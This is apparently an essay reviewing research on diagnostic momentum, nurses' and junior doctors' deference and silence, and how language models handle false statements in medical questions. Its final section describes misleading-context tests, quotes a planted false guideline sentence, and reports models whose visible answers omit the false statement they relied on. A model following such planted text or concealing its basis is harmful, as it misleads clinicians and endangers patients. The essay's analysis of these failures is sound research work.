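An experiment can assign the diagnosis at random, which removes the main weakness of the triage study. In an experiment that the psychologist Maurice Temerlin published in 1968, clinicians evaluated a man after hearing that a prestigious expert had judged him psychotic. The man was mentally healthy and was working with the experimenters. He showed no symptoms of psychosis, yet many of the clinicians agreed with the expert. No laboratory test could have contradicted the expert, so the effect may be weaker for illnesses that a scan or blood test can rule out. The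 clinicians also heard the diagnosis and the expert's credentials together, so it is hard to say which persuaded them.

*Diagnostic momentum in physical therapy clinical reasoning* (2024) reports an experiment with 75 practising physical therapists. All read about a patient referred for left shoulder pain who had warning signs of a heart attack. For some, chosen at random, the case also included an exercise stress test that had ruled out a heart attack. Of the 35 therapists who did not see the test, 11 (31.4%) would have referred the patient to another clinician, compared with 5 of the 40 (12.5%) who saw it. The difference is of borderline statistical significance.

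The study is weak evidence of momentum because therapists who became less worried after reading the negative stress test were responding to a test result, not just a label, even if the warning signs should have counted for more. The other group is more troubling because its therapists saw no reassuring test, yet 24 of 35 would still have treated the shoulder. They may have trusted the referral, or they may not have recognised the warning signs. The study can't distinguish the two because every therapist read a case with a referral.

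Two Dutch experiments varied the suggested diagnosis itself. In one, *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) wrote six referral letters in which the family doctor suggested the right diagnosis, a plausible wrong one or none. The 39 medical interns in the main analysis scored 0.57 out of 1 with a right suggestion, 0.51 with a wrong one and 0.46 with none, differences that could be due to chance. But they listed fewer possible diagnoses when the letter suggested one, whether right or wrong, about 1.5 per case instead of 1.85. A shorter list may not matter on the first day, but it may matter later if the illness takes an unexpected turn and nobody has the alternative in mind.

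Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, found a much larger effect. Nineteen residents diagnosed twelve written cases, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a colleague. They were right 57% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Every case included a suggestion, so the study can't separate how much of the 37-point gap was harm from wrong suggestions and how much was help from right ones.

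The residents' average confidence stayed between 64% and 67% whether their diagnosis was right or wrong and whichever suggestion they had seen. A colleague might naturally ask at a handover how sure they were, but the answer would not have shown which diagnoses to doubt.

An accurate diagnosis can also make a new one harder to reach. *Diagnostic inequalities relating to physical healthcare among people with mental health conditions* describes an experiment by McDonald and colleagues in which nurses read about a patient with a possible heart attack. On average, the nurses put the probability of a heart attack at 50.6% when the patient had no mental illness and 35% when the patient had psychosis. In a similar experiment with physicians, Isbell and colleagues found that 59.4% correctly diagnosed a patient's anaemia, compared with 40.7% when the patient also had depression, though the difference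 could have been due to chance.

### Is the cause bias or missing knowledge?

In *The importance of cognitive errors in diagnosis and strategies to minimize them* (2003), Croskerry attributes a critical subset of diagnostic errors to failures of perception, mental shortcuts that fail, and biases. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues objected in 2017 that missing knowledge explains more of the errors than bias does. In their view, doctors often accept a wrong diagnosis because they don't know enough about the right one to recognise it.

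One case in the referral-letter experiment illustrates the objection. The patient had ovarian torsion, a twisted ovary that can cause pain much like appendicitis. The correct diagnosis was made by 2 of 12 interns with no suggestion, 2 of 15 with the wrong suggestion of appendicitis, and 6 of 12 with the right suggestion. The wrong suggestion barely lowered accuracy because nearly all the interns would have missed the diagnosis anyway.

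Experiments on diagnostic error can hold doctors' knowledge roughly constant while varying the information they see. In a 2024 study by Staal and colleagues, residents were split into two groups that differed in which cases came with a wrong suggested diagnosis. One patient had toxic megacolon, a dangerous swelling of the large bowel. Every resident who saw that diagnosis suggested agreed with it, while 20% of those who saw ileus (a bowel that has stopped moving) suggested reached the right diagnosis. A difference in knowledge between the groups is unlikely to explain a gap that large. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* draws on five experiments of this general kind, with 265 residents in all. In one, residents did significantly worse on cases that contained a striking but irrelevant finding than on cases without one.

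This reply shows that suggestions change diagnoses, but it doesn't explain why doctors accept them. A resident who cannot tell toxic megacolon from ileus has good reason to take a colleague's word, and would then be right or wrong depending on which diagnosis the colleague suggested. A lack of knowledge would therefore produce the same pattern that researchers describe as bias.

Better evidence comes from studies that measure knowledge or attention directly. Staal and colleagues tracked the residents' eyes. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion and found the right diagnosis had spent 6.3 seconds on the details that pointed to it, compared with about 4 seconds in all other conditions. Those who accepted the wrong suggestion looked at these details for 3.9 seconds, about as long as residents whose suggestion was right, but did not draw the right conclusion. They seem more likely to have lacked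 knowledge than to have refused to see contrary evidence, although the successful residents may simply have tried harder. Staal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mamede and colleagues, in which clinicians who knew more of the features that distinguish one disease from another were less susceptible to bias.

So Norman and colleagues are probably right that whether someone accepts a wrong suggestion depends on how much they know, and that the suggestion then determines which mistake they make. Temerlin's result is harder to explain this way, since practising clinicians presumably knew what psychosis looks like and many still diagnosed it in a healthy man.

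The dispute matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. If doctors lack knowledge, hospitals should teach them to tell similar diseases apart. If the early label causes the errors, hospitals should change what doctors see first. Ly and colleagues propose giving them the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis (they also recommend better teaching). But withholding a correct diagnosis can lead doctors to miss the condition. Without the family doctor's suggestion, most of the interns missed the twisted ovary.

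### Why case reports exaggerate momentum

Much of the writing on momentum describes cases that ended badly, and people judge a case differently when they know how it ended. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on health care quality, acknowledges that any finding of diagnostic error is open to hindsight and "thus not entirely objective". When the patient in the earlier example turns out to have had a heart attack, it seems an obvious clue that his pain began on the stairs. At the time, that was one of thirty details, and most patients with the same detail had gastritis.

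Momentum is especially exposed to this problem because Croskerry's definition includes the phrase "without adequate evidence", and a reviewer who knows the diagnosis was wrong will seldom find the evidence adequate. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* used pairs of invented cases. In both versions of a case, a resident follows the same reasoning, settles on one diagnosis and fails to consider another. In one version the patient recovers on the treatment. In the other the patient does not, which reveals that the resident missed the right diagnosis. Only the second version would normally become a case report.

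Reviewing only failures can make a harmless habit look like a cause. Suppose ward teams accept the emergency department's diagnosis without re-examining it in all 1,000 admissions, and 900 of the diagnoses are right. A reviewer who reads only the 100 failures will find that the team accepted the diagnosis unquestioned every time, and may conclude that this caused the failures. But the teams also accepted the 900 correct diagnoses unquestioned, which saved time and did no harm.

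To measure the harm this habit does, researchers have to include the patients for whom it worked. Ly and colleagues counted every visit with heart failure in the triage line, whatever the outcome. They found a difference in testing of less than five percentage points, which is much less dramatic than the case reports but a better guide to how an existing diagnosis usually affects care.

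## Why do nurses and junior doctors keep silent when they see a mistake?

A mistake can also go uncorrected even when someone close to the patient could stop it, as the paralysed motorcyclist's nurses could have. The best-known study of why such people go along with a mistake is a field experiment that Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966.

### An overdose ordered by telephone

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. None of them had met him. He asked each nurse to find a drug called Astroten in the medicine cabinet. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, but he told the nurse to give a patient 20 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and promised to sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

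The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any patient took one. To obey, a nurse had to trust a stranger, accept a telephone order against hospital rules, use a drug not on the ward's stock list and exceed the printed maximum dose. Of the 22 nurses, 21 went to give it. Only one asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. When the researchers described the same situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, 31 said they would refuse.

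In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment under conditions closer to ordinary practice. The caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew and ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar sedative. The nurses could consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 prepared to give the dose.

A drop from 95% to 11% is far too large to be chance, but Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so their study can't show which of them mattered. Knowledge of the drug probably did, because a nurse who has often given Valium can recognise an excessive dose, whereas Hofling's nurses could check the doctor's order only against a label. Colleagues probably helped too, since they could give a second opinion and share the blame for refusing.

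The effect of the doctor's name is harder to guess. Schwappach and Gehring (2014) interviewed 32 doctors and nurses in Swiss cancer departments for *Trade-offs between voice and silence*. Interviewees described it as considerably easier to challenge colleagues they knew well, though a nurse might still find it harder to refuse a doctor she will meet again.

Neither percentage is a general rate of obedience. Simply Psychology also describes a larger, more recent simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, in which an actor playing a senior physician gave 48 paediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect order for a heart-rhythm drug. Exactly half the teams followed it.

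### Three kinds of silence

When the researchers interviewed Hofling's nurses afterwards, about half of the 21 who had obeyed said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe.

Other people know that something is wrong and still don't say so. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 59 students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine each assisted an actor playing a senior doctor. The actor kept trying to put a breathing tube into a mannequin while its oxygen level fell, and he dismissed questions and offers of help. The researchers judged from the videos that every student had realised the patient was in danger, but 21 of the 59 never directly challenged him.

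Those 21 students did speak up indirectly. On average, they asked questions or made suggestions four times and read the oxygen level aloud five times. The students who challenged the doctor averaged three of each, but their simulations were shorter (77 seconds on average, against 123), so both groups hinted at about the same rate. One student said of a dangerously low oxygen level of 74%, "I think that's a little low". A hint like this lets a junior raise a concern without accusing anyone of a mistake, but the senior can easily ignore it.

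Someone may fail to challenge a mistake because they haven't noticed it, because they assume the senior person knows better, or because they know it is a mistake but fear the consequences of saying so. Only the second reason is deference in the strict sense. It resembles trust in a record entry, since in both cases a person accepts a statement because of its source.

In *Low on the Totem Pole*, Wachter (2005) describes a medical student who, while watching a child's heart operation, saw a team member insert a urinary catheter without first sterilising the area. The student was surprised, but he was new to the operating room and supposed that practice was different for children, so he said nothing.

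Deference like this is often reasonable, because the senior person usually knows more, and doctors sometimes exceed a label's maximum on purpose. But "he is probably right" is a poor reason not to ask when asking takes a few seconds. If nine out of ten orders above the printed maximum are deliberate, a nurse who queries all of them will catch one mistaken overdose for every ten short conversations.

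These three reasons for silence call for different remedies, and the remedies differ in how well they could apply to software:

- If nobody notices a mistake, the hospital can make it more conspicuous, for instance with a warning when a dose exceeds the maximum. The same approach could help a language model that misses one line in a long record.
- Someone who defers needs a way to judge the order apart from the standing of the person who gave it, such as knowledge of the drug, a second opinion or the doctor's reasons. This too could apply to a model, which may have both the order and the contradicting evidence in front of it and still go along with the order.
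- Fear calls for protection from anger and retaliation. A model has no career or friendships to lose, so this remedy has no obvious counterpart in software, although training that rewards agreement could produce similar behaviour.

It can be difficult to tell whether someone kept silent out of trust or fear. Hofling's team interviewed the nurses within about half an hour of the call, when they had just learned that they had been ready to give a double dose. "I assumed he knew" is easier to admit than "I was afraid of him", and the nurses did mention that doctors became seriously annoyed when someone refused a telephone order.

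### What a subordinate weighs

Many of the people whom Schwappach and Gehring interviewed considered whether the risk to the patient "justified" the cost of speaking up. Their reasoning can be written as a rule for when to speak:

chance that I am right × harm to the patient × chance that someone acts on it > cost to me

This multiplication helps to explain why rank has such a strong effect, although nobody does it at the bedside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm from the mistake is 100 and the penalty for speaking up is 20. A nurse who sees a fellow nurse make a mistake is 80% sure of it and thinks there is an 80% chance that the colleague will listen. Multiplying both by the harm gives 64, which is more than 20, so she speaks. If a senior surgeon does the same thing, she may be only 50% sure and think there is a 30% chance that he will listen. The result is now 15, so she stays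 silent even if the surgeon is polite. If he is known for his temper, the penalty rises as well.

Nearly everyone in the Swiss interviews said that hierarchy made it difficult to speak up. Many connected this with a gap in experience, and doubted their own reading of an incident because the other person was more senior. But knowledge alone may not be enough to make people speak up. In the breathing-tube simulation, the respiratory therapy students had practised managing a patient's airway for 70 hours on average, against 30 for the paramedic students, yet only 23 of 40 challenged the doctor, compared with 15 of the 19 paramedic students. The paramedic students had spent much longer working with real patients (38 weeks on average, against 6), which may have made them readier to act on their own judgement.

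Nurses and physicians can differ in how much potential for harm they see in the same situation. *Predictors of likelihood of speaking up about safety concerns* (Lyndon, Sexton and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 125 nurses and physicians on two American labour wards about two scenarios. In one, it is four in the morning, a baby's heart tracing has looked worrying for half an hour, and the physician declines to come in before 6:30. In the other, a clinician is about to insert a drip without washing their hands. On a scale from 2 to 10 that added together the ratings for both scenarios, nurses' ratings of the potential for harm averaged 8.4 and physicians' averaged 7.5.

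How high people rated the potential harm was the strongest single predictor of whether they said they would speak up. The gap between the professions is modest, and nobody knows which was more accurate, but it suggests that some apparent failures to speak up or listen are disagreements about how dangerous the situation is. A physician who sees less risk in the tracing may stay at home in good faith, while the nurse concludes that there is no point in calling her.

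However, the danger to the patient is only part of the explanation. For *Silence That Can Be Dangerous* (2014), Schwappach and Gehring asked 1,013 cancer staff, most of them nurses, to rate short descriptions of colleagues' mistakes on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers varied details such as the colleague's rank and who else was present.

| Mistake | Potential harm | Discomfort about speaking up | Likely to speak up |
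|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken in preparing medication | 5.79 | 2.39 | 90% |
| Prescription not properly checked | 5.67 | 3.16 | 89% |
| Rule broken in a lumbar puncture | 5.60 | 3.18 | 79% |
| Hands not disinfected | 5.68 | 3.85 | 68% |

Staff rated the four mistakes as about equally dangerous, but they were much less willing to mention unwashed hands, which they also found the most uncomfortable to raise. The two descriptions they were least likely to speak up about both involved a senior doctor who forgot to disinfect their hands.

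The survey also compared staff with and without managerial duties. Both groups rated the harm similarly, but managers had 45% lower odds of reporting discomfort and 71% higher odds of being likely to speak up. Junior staff evidently saw the same danger but found it harder to raise.

Murphy's *To err is human. To speak up?* describes a survey in which William Martinez and colleagues asked about 900 interns and residents what they would do if a colleague broke sterile technique while inserting a central line, a tube into a large vein. About nine in ten said they would speak up to a nurse, an intern or another resident, but only about six in ten would speak up to an attending physician. The breach was the same, so the difference must come from rank. The survey can't show whether they feared the attending or assumed the attending had a reason.

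Other questions help separate fear from deference. When an attending kept reading text messages on a ward round, only 9% of the residents would have said anything. They may have thought texting less dangerous, but they are very unlikely to have thought the attending had an expert reason for it. Among the labour-ward staff, 86% saw at least medium potential for harm in unwashed hands, but only 36% were likely to insist that the head of anaesthesiology wash them. Fifteen of the 125 rated the harm as high or very high and were still unlikely to speak to that person. None of them can have believed that a department head's hands need less washing, so fear of the consequences explains their silence better than deference does.

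Lyndon and colleagues also found that people were more likely to speak up about a colleague's unwashed hands when they thought the potential harm was greater, but this link was weaker when the colleague ranked higher. The correlation was 0.57 when the colleague was a nurse, 0.46 for a junior physician and 0.39 for the head of anaesthesiology.

Staff keep silent partly to protect other people. Twenty of the 32 Swiss interviewees said they mainly wanted to avoid humiliating a colleague in front of others, and more than a third worried about damaging the patient's trust. A third feared consequences for themselves, such as an angry reaction or a reputation for being difficult.

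Some staff keep silent because they don't expect anyone to listen. Several interviewees had stopped speaking up to particular colleagues after repeatedly raising the same problem without result. In a survey by Sexton and colleagues that Wachter cites, nearly half of surgeons did not want their co-workers to raise safety concerns during an operation, while almost every airline pilot wanted to be questioned about a possible mistake.

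One person's silence can also affect what others conclude. In *Speaking up*, Srivastava (2013) recounts how two physicians discovered after a patient's death that each had doubted he was fit for surgery but hadn't said so. To the rest of the team, it would have looked as if two doctors had seen the patient and found no reason to object, much as three copied notes can look like three separate diagnoses.

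### Psychological safety

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake, asking a basic question or telling a superior that something looks wrong. In terms of the rule above, psychological safety lowers what people expect to lose by speaking and usually raises their expected chance of being heard, but it does little if the nurse has not noticed that the dose is wrong.

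In the 1990s Edmondson compared medication errors in hospital nursing units, expecting the better-led units to have fewer, but they had more recorded errors. Her explanation was that nurses in those units were more willing to report them. If one unit makes 20 errors a month and reports 16, while another makes 40 and reports 10, the safer unit has the worse record. A hospital that punished units for high counts would teach staff to report less.

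Whether people speak up depends on the reaction they expect. Schwappach and Gehring cite research by Detert and Edmondson showing that employees have their own theories about how leaders will respond, and that these theories hold them back whether or not they are accurate. Mistaken theories are hard to correct, because people who stay silent don't find out that their boss would have been grateful.

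A single reaction can also confirm the belief. Three days after the child's heart operation, the student learned that the child had a fever and bacteria in her urine, and he mentioned the unsterile catheter on the ward round. One senior doctor told him that he shouldn't have said so where the family might overhear, another told him that he should have spoken up at the time, and neither thanked him. Wachter acknowledges that the second doctor may have meant to be supportive, but a student who had heard both would have good reason to think that any timing was wrong.

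Leaders may not know their teams feel this way. In Sexton's survey, nearly 80% of senior surgeons rated teamwork in the operating room as strong, compared with 10% of anaesthesia residents.

### Do people do what they say they would?

Most of the percentages above come from people imagining a situation, and Hofling's study is the usual reason for distrusting such answers. Of the nurses and students who read about the telephone call, 94% said they would refuse the order, but only 5% of the nurses who received the call refused. The two groups were different people in different hospitals, and 21 of the 33 who made predictions were still students. The comparison therefore shows that good intentions are weak evidence of good behaviour, but not how large the gap would be if the same nurses had both made predictions and received the call.

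Another reason for the gap is that a written scenario points out the mistake. Hofling's nurses had to find it on a label at night, with an impatient doctor on the telephone, and about half of those who obeyed never did. Surveys of this kind therefore leave out people who stay silent because they don't notice a mistake. They probably also understate deference, because a researcher who describes something as a broken rule has already decided for respondents that the senior person is wrong.

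Some questionnaires don't ask about interrupting a mistake. One item listed in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* describes a friend who has already given an antibiotic to the wrong patient, and asks how likely the nurse is to tell the friend to report it. A nurse might well do so and still be unable to stop a surgeon during an operation.

Comparisons within a survey are more trustworthy than its totals. If 90% of residents say they would correct a nurse and 60% say they would correct an attending, both figures may be too high, but exaggeration could explain the whole gap only if it were much greater for one question than the other. Still, the reasons people give for staying silent can mislead. Swiss staff said the presence of patients and relatives was a reason to keep quiet. In the breathing-tube simulation, an actor playing the patient's distressed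 sister questioned both the doctor and some of the students. Of the respiratory therapy students, 17 of 20 challenged the doctor when the sister was present and 6 of 20 when she was not. Relatives who ask questions may have a different effect from those who only watch.

Observation can also reveal effects that a survey would miss. For *Nurses' voice* (2020), Krenz, Burtscher and colleagues filmed 39 simulated emergencies at a Swiss university hospital, where more senior doctors joined the team as the case developed. They scored each team's hierarchy by counting one point for every resident and two for every consultant. In teams with more doctors, nurses voiced suggestions and doubts roughly as often, but each extra point was associated with an extra delay of about 30 seconds before a nurse first did so. Part of this delay may be an artefact, because in the 28 of 81 phases when no nurse voiced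 anything, the researchers counted the length of the whole phase as the delay. If the effect is real, a consultant's arrival would delay a nurse's first suggestion or doubt by about a minute, which matters when a patient's heart has stopped.

Simulations probably make speaking up look easier than it is, because no real patient is watching and the participants won't need a reference from the senior doctor. Violato and colleagues' students had also practised speaking up for patient safety in a teaching laboratory about three weeks earlier, yet more than a third never directly challenged the doctor.

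## Do AI models believe false statements in a record and pass them on?

Some of Hofling's nurses trusted a doctor's order over the printed label. Researchers can put a language model in a similar position by asking it a medical question and, if it answers correctly, adding a false statement and asking again. This misleading-context test mainly measures the share of correct answers that change.

### One false sentence

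Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 10,932 multiple-choice questions in *MedMisBench*. One of their false sentences begins "Revised clinical guidelines have reduced the manic duration threshold to 5 days" and concludes that the symptoms best fit bipolar I disorder. No such revision exists. Mania normally has to last a week for that diagnosis, so the sentence gives a model an official-sounding reason to choose a wrong option.

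For each question, a language model wrote a true sentence supporting the correct option and a false one supporting each wrong option. In the main version, the tested model received only one of the false sentences. In a second version, it received all the sentences, including the true one.

The researchers tested seven models, four of them at two settings for how much they reason before answering, for a total of 11 configurations. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% on the original questions to 38.0% with one false sentence added. Of the originally correct answers, 51.5% changed, including 45.4% that changed to the option the false sentence supported, so the models were following the sentence and not just being distracted by extra text.

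When true and false sentences appeared together, models changed only 18.7% of their correct answers, and average accuracy was almost back to normal at 70.5%. The average hides some of these losses because the true sentence also helped the models correct answers they had first got wrong. On one set of expert-level questions, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 56.3% even though a quarter of the correct answers changed. The models also differed greatly, with GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning changing 4.2% of its correct answers and MedGemma 27B, a model adapted for medicine, changing 52.0%.

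The single false sentence resembles the "PE" in the 78-year-old's record, which no other entry contradicted. The mixed version is closer to the case of the motorcyclist, whose nurses had recorded the truth. Its result suggests that a contradicting entry can protect a model from false ones, but the test made the contradiction easy to use. The true sentence was next to the false ones and directly supported the correct answer, while the nurse's observation was one line in several days of notes.

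Models that scored well on the original medical questions were not reliably better at resisting false statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning had the best score (83.5%), but it lost 65.0% of its correct answers when a single false sentence was added. GPT-5.4 scored almost as well (81.3%) and lost 36.1% of its correct answers. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly more resistant but made both Gemini models less so. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the smaller of the two, the share of correct answers lost rose from 37.5% to 54.0%.

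A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the items and judged that the official answer was still the best one in 84% of them after the false sentence was added. In the other 16%, a model that changed its answer may not have made a mistake.

The panel also judged that 34 of the 89 responses (38.2%) were wrong, relied on the false sentence and could seriously harm a patient. The sample contained too many failures to estimate how often a false statement leads to a dangerous answer, since 84% of the responses the panel saw were wrong, whereas the three models that produced them were wrong between 47% and 70% of the time in the full test. The panel's judgments do show that many of the failures were serious, although the share of responses in this category falls from 38.2% to 20.2% if both reviewers of a response had to reach that verdict independently.

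### Does the source matter?

Zhou and colleagues attributed some of the false sentences to an authority, which could be a guideline, a discharge note, a standard procedure or a senior doctor. They attributed others to the patient and gave no source for the rest.

| Share of correct answers that changed | Authority | No source | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 47.1% | 55.1% | 6.0% |
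| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (medium reasoning) | 49.6% | 58.2% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high reasoning) | 94.1% | 84.6% | 13.9% |
| MedGemma 27B | 80.9% | 75.4% | 38.0% |
| Average of all 11 configurations | 69.5% | 65.2% | 18.5% |

Sentences with no source did almost as much damage on average as those attributed to an authority, and did more in GPT-5.4 and Claude, so deference to authority seems to explain little of the 69.5%. Adding the patient's name made a sentence much less damaging.

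Part of that gap could have come from the content of the statements, since the least effective type of falsehood was more often attributed to patients. So the researchers swapped the sources on a smaller set of questions and retested three of the models. Claude evidently still gave less weight to patients, changing 10.8% of its correct answers when the claim came from a patient and 46.6% when the same kind of claim came from an authority.

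Whether it is good to discount what a patient says depends on the subject. The patients in this test mostly hold mistaken opinions about medicine. One has read that only a tenth of certain tumours are one-sided, and a doctor should discount that too. But patients are often the best source on their own history. The man whose record falsely listed an embolism corrected an error that several clinicians had accepted, and the test doesn't show whether a model would have believed him over his problem list.

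### An answer without reasons

In all these sentences, the false claim came with some medical content. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared such false evidence with a bare assertion, for example "The clinical guideline states that the correct answer is B." The comparison used 8,627 of the same questions, and for each one the assertion named the same wrong option and source as the false evidence. Such an assertion is a little like a handover that gives only the conclusion "gastritis" and no findings.

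In all three models tested, the bare assertion led to the suggested wrong option more often than false evidence did. GPT-5.4 chose that option 5% of the time with nothing added, 21% with false evidence and 49% with the bare assertion. The figures for gpt-oss-120b, a large model whose reasoning anyone can read, were 8%, 43% and 62%. For R1-14B, a much smaller model, they were 12%, 63% and 73%.

Giving a reason may have made a claim less persuasive because the model could recognise the reason as wrong. A model that has learned how long mania must last can reject a false threshold, but "the answer is B" contains no medical fact to check. That would also explain why the gap was widest in GPT-5.4, which had the most medical knowledge of the three. The models may instead have treated the assertion as an answer key, which no patient's record contains. True assertions raised the share of correct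 answers above 88% in every model, so the models followed the hint whether it was true or false.

The assertion had almost no effect when it was attributed to a patient. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often when the assertion came from an authority, 53 points more often when it had no source, and only 4 points more often when it came from a patient. Here authority did add to the effect, perhaps because the model had no content to judge. But each question carried only one source, so the three figures come from different questions, and the gaps between them may partly reflect the questions.

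The size of all these effects depends on how researchers word the question. When given false evidence, GPT-5.4 lost 19.3% of its correct answers in this experiment, but between 24.8% and 46.8% on the same three sets of questions in MedMisBench. The main known difference between the two tests is the wording of the prompt. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than its totals, as in the surveys of nurses and doctors.

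R1-14B also changed 20.5% of its correct answers when Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated the questions without adding anything. But only 5.2% changed to the option that the false statements supported, compared with 69.4% after false evidence and 86.0% after an assertion.

### What the visible answer leaves out

A clinician could discount an AI record reader's conclusion if the answer showed that it rested on a doubtful entry. Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether answers mentioned the false statement in 1,153 questions where that statement had no source. GPT-5.4's visible response left out the false evidence 52% of the time and the bare assertion 87% of the time.

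The two open models also show their reasoning, the text they produce before the answer. The false statement was missing from only 2% to 19% of those texts, so the models usually referred to it while reasoning and then often dropped it from the response. OpenAI does not release GPT-5.4's full reasoning, so people outside the company can't make this comparison for that model.

When a model's answer doesn't mention the false statement, the model may have ignored it or followed it. Among GPT-5.4's responses that didn't mention the statement, only 2% chose the suggested option after false evidence, compared with 61% after a bare assertion. A clinician who doesn't know what was in the record can't tell whether the model followed the false statement, and a second model that read only the visible responses also missed most of the errors.

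False evidence and assertions may affect the reasoning at different points. The researchers took 40 texts in which R1-14B had reached the suggested wrong answer without mentioning the false statement. They cut each text off at various points, attached the first part to the original question without the false statement, and let the model finish it 30 times. With false evidence, the model typically reached the wrong answer at least half the time once it had the first third of the text. With an assertion, it needed almost three quarters of the text. This suggests that false evidence changes the argument early, while an assertion mainly affects the conclusion. But the researchers had no comparison texts written without a false statement, and models may settle on an answer late even then.

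### How much should a sensible reader move?

Changing an answer to match a false record can be the right decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's symptoms make a reader 80% sure of diagnosis A and 20% sure of diagnosis B, and that a discharge note then lists B. If discharge notes list B for 90% of patients who have B and 5% of patients who have A, the note is 18 times as likely for a patient with B as for one with A. The odds of A against B fall from 4:1 to 4:18, so the reader should now be only about 18% sure of A. The reader should therefore switch to B, even if this note happens to be wrong, but a misleading-context test would count the switch as a failure.

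A reader who started out 98% sure of A should still have been 73% sure after reading the same note, and should have kept that answer. Whether a model should change its answer therefore depends on how sure it was to begin with. Zhou and colleagues chose their questions by whether the model's first answer was correct, but some of those answers were probably little better than guesses.

How far a reader should trust a statement also depends on what it is about. A reader can't tell from chest pain whether a patient had a blood clot years ago, so they have to rely on the record or ask. But a model can check a general medical claim, such as how long mania must last for a diagnosis, against what it learned in training, although guidelines may have changed since then. The most damaging sentences in MedMisBench were general claims of this kind. Invented exceptions and contraindications changed 64.1%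 of correct answers, and false thresholds changed 60.9%. Such claims should rarely change a well-informed reader's answer, so most of these changes look like real failures.

The hospital errors, by contrast, were each a false fact about a particular patient, such as a past embolism, a hysterectomy in a man's record or an order for heparin that nobody placed. The nearest category in MedMisBench consists of irrelevant or exaggerated details in the patient's story, which changed only 20.9% of correct answers. That figure is hard to use because most of these details came from patients, whose statements the models discounted anyway. The test therefore gives no good estimate of how often a model would accept a false diagnosis from a problem list.

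The models' treatment of sources is harder to defend, because on average they gave a named guideline barely more weight than a sentence of unknown origin. One excuse is that these were exam questions, in which students are expected to accept the facts given about the patient. If models have learned that convention from exam questions, they are likely to apply it to medical records too, even though records can contain false statements.

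Exams also give models no way to check a claim, whereas a doctor who reads about a surprising new guideline can look it up. Zhou and colleagues let two models search the web on the 93 hardest questions. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 22 of its 27 correct answers after reading a false sentence. With search, it changed 5 of 31. Flash-Lite, the smaller model, improved less, from 18 of 23 to 11 of 27. The numbers are small, but Pro's improvement is too big to be luck. However, a web search can only show what a guideline recommends, not what happened to a particular patient.

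Warning the models that the added text might be false helped less. On a separate set of 600 questions, the share of correct answers that changed fell by 10 to 14 percentage points with a warning, but three models still lost between 28.5% and 57.4% of their correct answers.

The study can't show how many doctors the same sentences would have misled, because the clinicians on the panel could see the correct answers. The Dutch experiment suggests that the number would not be small, since residents did much worse after a colleague's wrong suggestion than after a right one.

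### Longer cases and whole records

In both experiments with exam questions, the false statement was a single sentence added to a short text. A real record may run to thousands of words, and a model can overlook an entry in the middle of it. *RxEval* (2026) found 137 cases in which two Gemini models chose a drug that appeared on the patient's own allergy list. When the researchers repeated the list at the end of the prompt, the models avoided such drugs in 117 of those cases (85.4%). The models might have avoided some of them on a second attempt anyway, but the result suggests that they could interpret an allergy entry and had overlooked it. *PhysicianBench* (2026) describes an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that retrieved a relevant diagnosis code from the record and then left it out of its assessment. A model could also overlook a false entry deep in a long record, so tests with one prominent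 sentence may exaggerate the danger from false entries, and they can't measure the danger of overlooking true ones.

Information about a patient also arrives over time. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned published case reports into sequences of about 26 observations and gave nine models the observations one at a time. In 318 cases they inserted a strong or weak version of an observation that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. When the misleading observation came early, the strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one. The models still gave the wrong diagnosis extra weight after all the true observations had arrived. Very little of that weight should have remained, because the true observations were enough to rule out every alternative on the list. Keeping some was reasonable, since nobody had withdrawn the misleading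 observation.

An earlier judgement can have a similar effect. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested models on estimating the risk that intensive care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Raising the earlier estimate shown to the model from 10% to 90%, while keeping the current findings the same, raised its new estimate by 26.2 points. This looks like diagnostic momentum, but the main model was small and hardly better than chance at the task (0.545 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A model that is so unsure of the answer has some reason to lean on an earlier opinion, just as an unsure resident does.

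Seeing their own previous estimates raised the average error of all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tested. In the main model, the earlier estimate made the new one worse in 46% of cases and better in 30%.

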